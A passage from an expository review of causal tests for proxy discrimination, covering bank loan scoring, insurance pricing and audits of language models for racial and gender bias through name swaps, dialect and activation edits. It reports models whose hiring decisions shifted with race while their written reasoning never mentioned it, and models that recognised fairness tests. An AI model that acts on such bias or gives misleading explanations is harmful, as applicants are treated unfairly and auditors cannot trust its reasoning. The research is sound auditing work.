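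$$J = U_J - A - N, \qquad S = 40 + 5J + kN$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$S = 40 + 5(U_J - A) + (k - 5)N$$

If the bank ignores names, k is 0, and a name common in group 1 still lowers the applicant's score by 5 points through its effect on her job. To remove the name's influence, the bank must set k to 5, which adds points for the name. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that ignoring a proxy is enough if the proxy affects none of the other inputs.

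Kilbertus and colleagues' intervention changes the name a person has in the world, so her job changes too. An input-level test changes only the name on a completed form. The rule with k = 5 therefore passes their test, but changing the name on the form moves the score by 5 points. Their graph has only one variable for the name, which makes the two tests easy to confuse.

To choose k, the bank must know how much the name itself affects people's jobs. Comparing people with and without such names would overstate the effect, because people with such names more often belong to group 1, whose job grades are lower for other reasons as well. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot generally establish whether a decision exhibits unresolved discrimination, by constructing two causal models that produce the same data, one with unresolved discrimination and one without.

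The same reviewer doubted that proxies were the right thing to control for, since gender affects employment through opportunities and social attitudes as well as names. The bank's adjusted rule has this limitation because it removes the effect of the name but keeps the 5 points that an applicant loses in other ways for belonging to group 1.

### Religious holidays in a bank's program

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a regulator who must certify a bank's loan system as fair. The bank wants to keep its program secret, but it tells the regulator which inputs the program uses and how it obtains them, and lets her run the program on any inputs she likes.

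A variable is sensitive if a bank should not base decisions on it, and the law usually determines which variables are sensitive. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that a proxy for a sensitive variable is always an effect of it. Chockler and Halpern give two reasons why this can be wrong, one of which is that a proxy can be a cause of the sensitive variable. For example, the religion of an applicant's parents reveals a lot about the applicant's religion and is a cause of it. Chockler and Halpern therefore treat every cause of a sensitive variable as sensitive too.

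The other, more serious reason is that other inputs can reveal an applicant's religion. Suppose the program uses social media posts to determine which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. People's religion affects which holidays they celebrate, but the program treats the holidays as a separate input. If the regulator changes the religion field from Jewish to Christian, the program's data still shows that the applicant celebrates Passover, and the program may make the same decision as before. The bank's engineers might not know that the program uses this information.

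In a causal graph, an arrow runs from the applicant's religion (A) to the holidays (H), but none runs from the religion field (R) to H. Because changing R leaves H unchanged, an analyst can run an input-level test without a model of society, but the test misses the proxy. An attribute-level test would change H, but only if the analyst had an equation for how religion affects it. An analyst could probably write a reasonable equation for holidays, but writing one for someone's browsing history would be much harder.

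Several inputs together may also reveal an attribute that none of them reveals alone. Chockler and Halpern cite an experiment in which Google showed advertisements promising large salaries more often to simulated users who had declared themselves male than to simulated women. They point out that the blogs people follow, the words in their posts and their shopping could reveal their gender even if they declared nothing.

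### Checking the data and then the program

Chockler and Halpern therefore propose two checks. The regulator first looks for proxies in the bank's data. She classifies some inputs as allowed, meaning that the bank may use them although they are correlated with a sensitive variable. Salary might be one. (Kilbertus and colleagues' resolving variables play the same role.) Let W be the allowed inputs and D the others. In simplified form, the data must satisfy

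$$\frac{|P(A = a) - P(A = a \mid D = d)|}{sd(A)} < \varepsilon$$

$$\frac{|P(A = a \mid W = w) - P(A = a \mid W = w, D = d)|}{sd(A)} < \varepsilon$$

Here sd(A) is the standard deviation of A, and ε is a tolerance the regulator chooses. The first condition means the disallowed inputs reveal almost nothing about the attribute. The second means they reveal almost nothing about it beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal. Both must hold for every combination of inputs, and every subset of them, that enough applicants share.

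The second condition is necessary because an input may be informative only in combination with another. Chockler and Halpern's example is pet ownership, which might be equally common among men and women but go with a high salary only among men. The following figures for 200 applicants are invented to fit it:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High salary, pet | 50 | 25 |
| High salary, no pet | 0 | 25 |
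| Low salary, pet | 0 | 25 |
| Low salary, no pet | 50 | 25 |

Half the pet owners are women, and so are half the people with high salaries, so neither pet ownership nor a high salary reveals anything about gender by itself. But everyone with a high salary and no pet is a woman. A bank that knew applicants' salaries and whether they owned pets could identify some applicants' gender with certainty.

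*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) also allows for proxies that work only in some circumstances. It calls one variable a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first lets someone infer the second. In a town with separate schools for boys and girls, for example, the name of an applicant's school reveals their gender, though it may not elsewhere. The definition is logical, so it is less suited to proxies such as a neighbourhood where 90 per cent of residents belong to one group. Chockler and Halpern's conditions use probabilities, so they can detect this kind of proxy.

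After checking the data, the regulator runs the program. She changes the sensitive variables, recomputes whatever the program calculates from them, and holds the allowed variables at the applicant's actual values. The program is fair if the decision stays the same for every possible applicant. Chockler and Halpern require identical decisions, not just the equal probabilities that Kusner and colleagues require, because the bank's known inputs leave nothing uncertain.

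The race-blind rule passes this second check, since changing the race field does not affect the score. But job and neighbourhood are both informative about race, so the rule fails the check for proxies unless the regulator allows both. Together, the two checks detect what the input-level test misses.

However, the check for proxies tests what the inputs reveal, not how the program uses them, so a program that receives an applicant's holidays and ignores them would fail. A lender with hundreds of inputs might also find the check almost impossible to pass, because some combination of inputs will probably predict race, and a regulator who searches through enough combinations will find some that do so by chance. Chockler and Halpern accept that expecting complete independence would be unreasonable, and they let the regulator choose how much dependence to tolerate, a choice that could matter more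 than the rest of the procedure.

### Gender in the last digit of a salary

A bank could cheat by hiding a sensitive variable inside an allowed one. In Chockler and Halpern's example, the regulator lets a bank use salary and convert all salaries into a single internal currency. During the conversion, the bank changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the bank's program can then base its decisions entirely on gender.

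Neither check would reveal that the salary's last digit encodes gender. The altered salary already contains the applicant's gender, so no disallowed input can add information about it. When the regulator changes the gender field, she holds the salary fixed, so the gender encoded in its last digit stays the same. Chockler and Halpern therefore require the bank to disclose how it calculates each input, and rely on an alert regulator to compare the converted salaries with the originals.

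### When allowing a variable makes a system unfair

Allowing a variable usually makes a system more likely to pass. Suppose every woman has a low salary and every man a high one, and a bank approves large loans only for people with high salaries. If salary is not allowed, the system is unfair, because changing a woman's gender would raise her salary and get her the loan. If salary is allowed, the regulator holds it fixed, so the decision stays the same and the system is fair.

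The opposite can also happen. Suppose the women are also less impulsive than the men, and the bank approves anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity. Every man qualifies by salary and every woman by low impulsivity, so the bank approves everyone. The table shows what happens when the regulator changes a woman's gender.

| | Salary | Impulsivity | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman as she is | Low | Low | Approved |
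| As a man, nothing held fixed | High | High | Approved |
| As a man, salary held fixed | Low | High | Declined |

With no allowed variables, the system is fair because gender's effect on the decision through salary exactly offsets its effect through impulsivity. Allowing salary makes the system unfair, because gender then affects the decision through impulsivity alone.

A verdict of unfairness against a system that approves everybody is easier to understand as a warning about applicants who don't fit the pattern. A man with a low salary would be declined if he were as impulsive as other men. Kilbertus and colleagues set k to 5 to produce this kind of offset, so a regulator who allowed job grades and held them fixed would find that their rule favours one set of names.

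### Too many possible applicants

Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair to every possible applicant is co-NP-complete. Roughly, one example is enough to show that a system is unfair, but showing that it is fair may require checking every combination of inputs.

The proof uses a program that approves everyone with R = 0, and approves people with R = 1 only if their other inputs make a logical formula true. The program is fair exactly when the formula is true for every combination of those inputs, and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A fast method for certifying fairness would therefore also be a fast method for recognizing formulas that are always true, a standard example of a hard problem.

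Chockler and Halpern think this will rarely matter in practice, because a regulator needs to check only the combinations that real applicants have. For each applicant, she runs the program with every combination of the sensitive variables. With 10,000 applicants and 12 combinations of race and sex, that takes 120,000 runs, which is manageable for most programs. This answers an easier question than the original one, since a program could treat all 10,000 applicants fairly and the next one unfairly. Chockler and Halpern recommend repeating the checks periodically on new applicants.

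Finding proxies may be harder. Chockler and Halpern expect the regulator to use machine learning, but worry that the bank might have better software and exploit correlations that the regulator cannot find. The bank could also leave out the applicants who would expose a proxy, though Chockler and Halpern think complaints and fines would discourage this.

### Who decides what is allowed?

In Chockler and Halpern's scheme, the bank asks the regulator to allow a variable, and the regulator decides. Chockler and Halpern expect the bank to show business necessity, as companies do when they defend a practice with a disparate impact. For example, a bank might present data showing that, without salary information, its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending.

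A regulator who allows a variable declares the routes through it fair, and so faces the same moral choice as an analyst who uses path-specific effects. Chockler and Halpern say ethicists and society at large may have to resolve it. They borrow the example of a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past. This preference disproportionately excludes African-American applicants, and Chockler and Halpern would want a strong business case before allowing university rank. They also expect people who feel wronged by a certified system to challenge the list of allowed variables in court.

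Their scheme omits the duty in disparate-impact law to adopt a less harmful alternative if one is available. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a comparison that could fill this gap. If two algorithms predict repayment equally well and only one uses zip codes, the other is more equitable. More generally, Fagan argues that a decision-maker should use the tool with the weakest "total proxy power".

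Under this proposal, the bank would have to drop neighbourhood if a rule without it predicted repayment just as well. The choice is harder if dropping neighbourhood makes the predictions worse. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power as courts and programmers learn more, but someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

### Intent or effect

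American law on algorithmic proxies now depends heavily on which statute applies. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a credit scoring system to use age as a variable under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. A regulator could enforce this rule by inspecting the list of inputs or running an input-level test.

For neutral-looking criteria, the commentary prohibits only proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. Neither a causal test nor a correlation check can establish intention, though a check might provide evidence of it, for example by showing that an input reveals race but does not improve predictions of default. A bank would not be liable under this standard if its program learned to rely on neighbourhood without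 anyone intending it to. Many opponents of the rule told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability was especially important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence. One of the country's oldest civil rights groups has since filed the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain that practices with an unjustified disparate impact remain illegal regardless of federal policy. That standard calls for evidence about how groups fare under the practice, why the decision-maker uses it, and whether less harmful options exist.

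European law also covers unintentional discrimination. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) distinguishes "masking", in which a company deliberately uses something like a postal code to hide ethnic discrimination, from accidental discrimination by proxy, and describes the accidental kind as probably more common. The law can usually treat accidental discrimination by proxy as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. But according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), the organization and the victim may both fail to notice indirect discrimination, and the prohibition provides no clear-cut rule.

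A lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, shows the difference between intent and effect. The plaintiff, Mobley, is an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got no offers. In 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action over age. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, June 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company.

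The age claim depends on whether the software disadvantages older applicants as a group. Changing an age field would reveal little about that if the form had no such field, or if the software could infer age from the year someone left school.

### Testing insurance prices

Colorado and New York require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines two statistical tests that the states' proposals call for without naming the standards behind them. The first checks for conditional demographic parity, which requires that people with the same legitimate risk factors pay the same price on average, whatever their group. The second checks for proxy discrimination by measuring how much a factor's apparent effect changes when the analyst accounts for the protected attribute.

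The race-blind loan rule, 37 + 5J + 3Z, shows how both tests work. Suppose an analyst considers job grade the only legitimate factor. Assume as before that half the applicants are in each group, and also that U_J has a variance of 0.75 and is unrelated to U_Z. Fitting a straight-line formula to the scores, first without race and then with it, gives

$$S \approx 40.75 + 6.5J, \qquad S \approx 49 + 5J - 6A$$

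The 6-point deduction in the second formula is the average gap between people in different groups with the same job grade, so the rule violates conditional demographic parity. The fall from 6.5 to 5 shows that job grade was partly a proxy for race in the first formula. People with better jobs are more often in group 0, so they tend to live in neighbourhoods the bank rates more highly.

If the analyst also accepts neighbourhood as legitimate, the bank's own formula fits every score exactly, so adding race changes nothing and both tests find no discrimination. As with Chockler and Halpern's checks, the result depends on what the analyst accepts as legitimate. Unlike those checks, these tests need only a sample of prices and the facts about each customer, because the analyst changes neither A nor R.

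Huang and Hooker argue that auditors have been calculating the margin of error incorrectly. If b₁ and b₂ are a factor's estimated effects in the two formulas, then

$$Var(b_1 - b_2) = Var(b_1) + Var(b_2) - 2\,Cov(b_1, b_2)$$

The standard method omits the last term, as if the estimates were independent. But both come from the same prices, so they tend to rise and fall together. Leaving out the term overstates the uncertainty of their difference, so the test misses proxies.

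When applied to quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the standard method flagged no insurer for proxy discrimination. The corrected method found a statistically significant shift for all 34, and for 16 the shift exceeded the threshold for concern. All 34 failed the test of conditional demographic parity, with premiums $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk.

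Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer, because the data describe zip codes rather than individual customers and only approximate the protected attribute. They also warn that failing to find discrimination does not show that a company complies with the law, since the sample may be too small. They would require the company to show that any gap is within a set tolerance, and would add "insufficient information" as a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

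## Tests on language models, where the attribute has no field of its own

A bank's scoring rule takes a fixed list of inputs, so an analyst knows where to look for race. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, reads free text. An employer might paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. The résumé has no race field, but the candidate's name, college, clubs or way of writing may each represent race, so the single variable R becomes several.

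```
      ┌──► label ─────┐
      ├──► name ──────┤
A ────┤               ├───► H ───► Ŷ
      ├──► college ───┤
      └──► dialect ───┘
```

H is the model's internal state. As the model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers and derives its answer from them. An analyst can therefore intervene by adding a label that states the person's race, changing an indirect cue such as the name, or leaving the text alone and changing H.

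### Names and labels in job applications

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran an experiment like Bertrand and Mullainathan's on fourteen language models. They created 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model received one profile at a time and output a yes or no decision on whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows results for five of the models.

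| Model | Released | Callback rate, white minus Black names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not clearly different from zero) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap.

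These averages understate how often the name mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs accounts for the 2.12-point gap, but the answer changed with the name in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 per cent of all pairs. A model can therefore violate counterfactual fairness without favouring either group on average. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes such violations in résumé scores, which change with the name but in no consistent direction.

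Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the name, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a clinical program that changed its action in 8.7 per cent of pairs of identical runs. They therefore measured this variation, or "noise floor", in their own experiments, which compared labels with names in descriptions of patients in pain. In the larger experiment, on 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

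Labels did affect hiring decisions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated their sex, race and disability. They tested 29 models, 20 of which had undergone post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Those 20 selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. These are relative differences, so they are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' percentage points. In ten pairs of models with and without post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large in the post-trained models.

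Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the names in job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases. The models scored applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point hiring scale. Most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested showed a difference in the same direction, but this one is too small to establish an effect.

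### A company description that brings back the gap

The effect of a name also depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, race made almost no difference. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

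When the prompt included details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's description included phrases about diversity, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

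The racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex.

The added text was the same for every candidate, so it could not favour anyone by itself, but it changed how much the name mattered. An analyst who tests a language model with a short prompt therefore cannot assume the result will hold for the longer prompt an employer uses.

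### Dialect and stated identity

In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King reported that naming a speaker's race and indicating it through dialect could have opposite effects. They gave language models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and compared the adjectives that the models associated with the speakers. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most of the models associated African American English with traits more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race instead, the associations were more favourable.

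Newer models still show the dialect gap. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three tended to rate the African American English versions lower on positive traits. The gap generally grew when the models rated both versions together, and for two of the three it grew further when the prompt also named the dialects.

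Hofmann and colleagues named the speaker's race, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of the tweet. The results may therefore be compatible, although Kondapally and colleagues present the effect of naming the dialect as contrary to Hofmann's result. A model could give favourable answers about Black people and still rate writing lower when the prompt labels it African American English.

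Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found another difference between stating an identity and writing in a dialect associated with it. They asked two models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. The models refused more often when the prompt described the user as a Black man, and almost never refused when the request itself was in African American English. However, the dialect version began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" answer, so its informality might explain part of the effect. A request in informal standard English would have helped to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

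### Cues that disagree

The largest comparison of cues is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. The correct answers to these questions did not depend on race or sex. The prompts signalled the user's race through a label, a first name, an earlier conversation by someone of that race, or a translation of the question into African American English.

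For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a cue shifted the model's answer. They then correlated the shifts produced by different cues for the same race. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues produced the same pattern of shifts across prompts.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
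| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |

By contrast, the shifts for Black and white users with the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the answer more than which group it signals. The comparison probably overstates this, because the names and labels appeared in an extra line about the user, and adding any such line may shift the answers, whatever race it suggests.

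Their comparison of outcomes for Black and white users is stronger evidence, because most cues had the same format for both groups. They tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users while another indicated a disadvantage, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32 per cent of the time.

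If a Black-sounding name raises the salary a model recommends and African American English lowers it, causal consistency fails, and race has no single effect on the model's advice.

One reason for the disagreement is that some cues hardly signal race to the models. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99 per cent of the time from the label, 9 to 36 per cent from names, depending on the list, and less than 2 per cent from earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 also recommended salaries about $1,200 higher when it guessed that the user was Black instead of white, while the race the researchers intended to signal had no clear effect of its own. This supports Rose's advice to measure perceived race instead of assuming that a cue has conveyed it.

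But perceived race does not explain all the differences between dialects. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialects than the other two models' answers did. The wording itself may have caused this, although a model's guess about race is also an imperfect measure of what its other answers depend on.

### Checking what else a swap changes

A different name may change more than apparent race. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, tries to limit this by matching names. It starts with full names that people had rated for race, competence and hard work, and keeps 40 rated close to average for competence and hard work. The average competence ratings for the racial groups then range only from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. Matching can't remove every difference. A Hispanic name, for example, may also suggest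 that someone was born abroad, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also implies that matching on competence may remove part of the effect of perceived race.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names and checked their method in several ways:

- They compared names from the same racial group, to see how large a gap the method reports when race does not change.
- They planted gaps of known size in the rankings. A gap of 0.50 came out as 0.48, but the method could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.
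- They measured the effect of the order in which applicants appeared. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any difference between racial groups, or more.
- They asked the models what the requests were for. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

The models ranked those four applicants equally every time. They also ranked applicants equally when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't show that the models recognized the test and hid a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications differed too. They rotated the names among the applications so that each group's applications were equally strong on average.

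For dialect, the main alternative explanation is prestige. African American English differs from Standard American English both in who speaks it and in how much institutions respect it. Abdullah and Orji separated these factors by adding Nigerian Standard English, which has prestige, and Nigerian Pidgin, which has little. They put 260 sentences into all four varieties and measured how strongly ten models associated each variety with favourable or unfavourable adjectives for a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

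All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. If the models had responded only to the speaker's apparent race or nationality, the two Nigerian varieties should have fared alike. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so they may not match how Nigerians write, although two native speakers checked them.

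### Changing the internal representation

An analyst with access to a language model's activations can try to change H directly. This would be similar to making a loan officer perceive race without a cue, which nobody can do.

Karvonen and Marks first ran models on prompts that signalled different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ. (They also rescaled it, a detail omitted here.) If r₊ and r₋ are the averages, the midpoint between the groups along this direction is

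$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r lies along u. When the model later reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Suppose an activation contained only two numbers, u pointed along the first, and the group averages on that number were 3 and 7. The midpoint would be 5, so the edit would change both (8, 2) and (3, 2) to (5, 2). The edit gives every candidate the same value along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and Karvonen and Marks applied the edit in every layer.

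In four open models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others.

The edit also worked on a cue that was not used to build it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added an alumni group at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the edit removed most of this preference. This is evidence that the preference depended on something college affiliations and names have in common, which a text swap would not have revealed.

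Other evidence suggests that models may not represent race the same way for every prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched the activations of two small models for a part that would affect decisions as the applicant's name does. When they copied this part from one applicant to another, the decision matched the result of swapping the names 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Averaging it across applicants reduced racial bias in one model, Gemma 2B, by 37 to 57 per cent. But the method could fail when they reworded the prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. The part they used for Gemma covered 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it may have contained much besides race.

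### When the text swap finds nothing

A model may pass a text-swap test even though its activations still contain information about race that could affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3 per cent of applications with white names and 27.1 per cent with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and these favoured white and Black names almost equally often.

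Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with white names and shifted the model's activations by a multiple of their average difference between Black and white names. In some of the middle layers, a large enough multiple turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for applications with Black names had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions were easier to change for applicants with Black names.

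To check whether changing any name would have the same effect, they repeated the procedure with the difference between names from the same racial group. This changed far fewer decisions. However, these differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same number disturbed the model less. A comparison with disturbances of equal size would have been more convincing.

The main experiment also used very large changes. The average racial difference was about 1 per cent of the size of a typical activation, and changes to the middle layers had to be 40 times that difference to turn nearly all the approvals into rejections. No ordinary change of name would have this effect, so the experiment shows only that the model's decisions can depend on this information under some conditions, not that the model treats real applicants unfairly. That possible dependence is a reason to repeat the text swap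 with other prompts, as Karvonen and Marks did with company descriptions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why researchers should be cautious about naming what they have changed. An edit that alters a model's answers shows its effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the edit will work elsewhere. If two features always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them.

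Race and social class may be such a pair. If most of the Black-sounding names in the prompts also suggest lower social class, the direction will combine race and class, and removing it will remove both. Researchers could look for names that signal race and class independently, but Gaddis's results for Bria and Tamika suggest that such names are hard to find.
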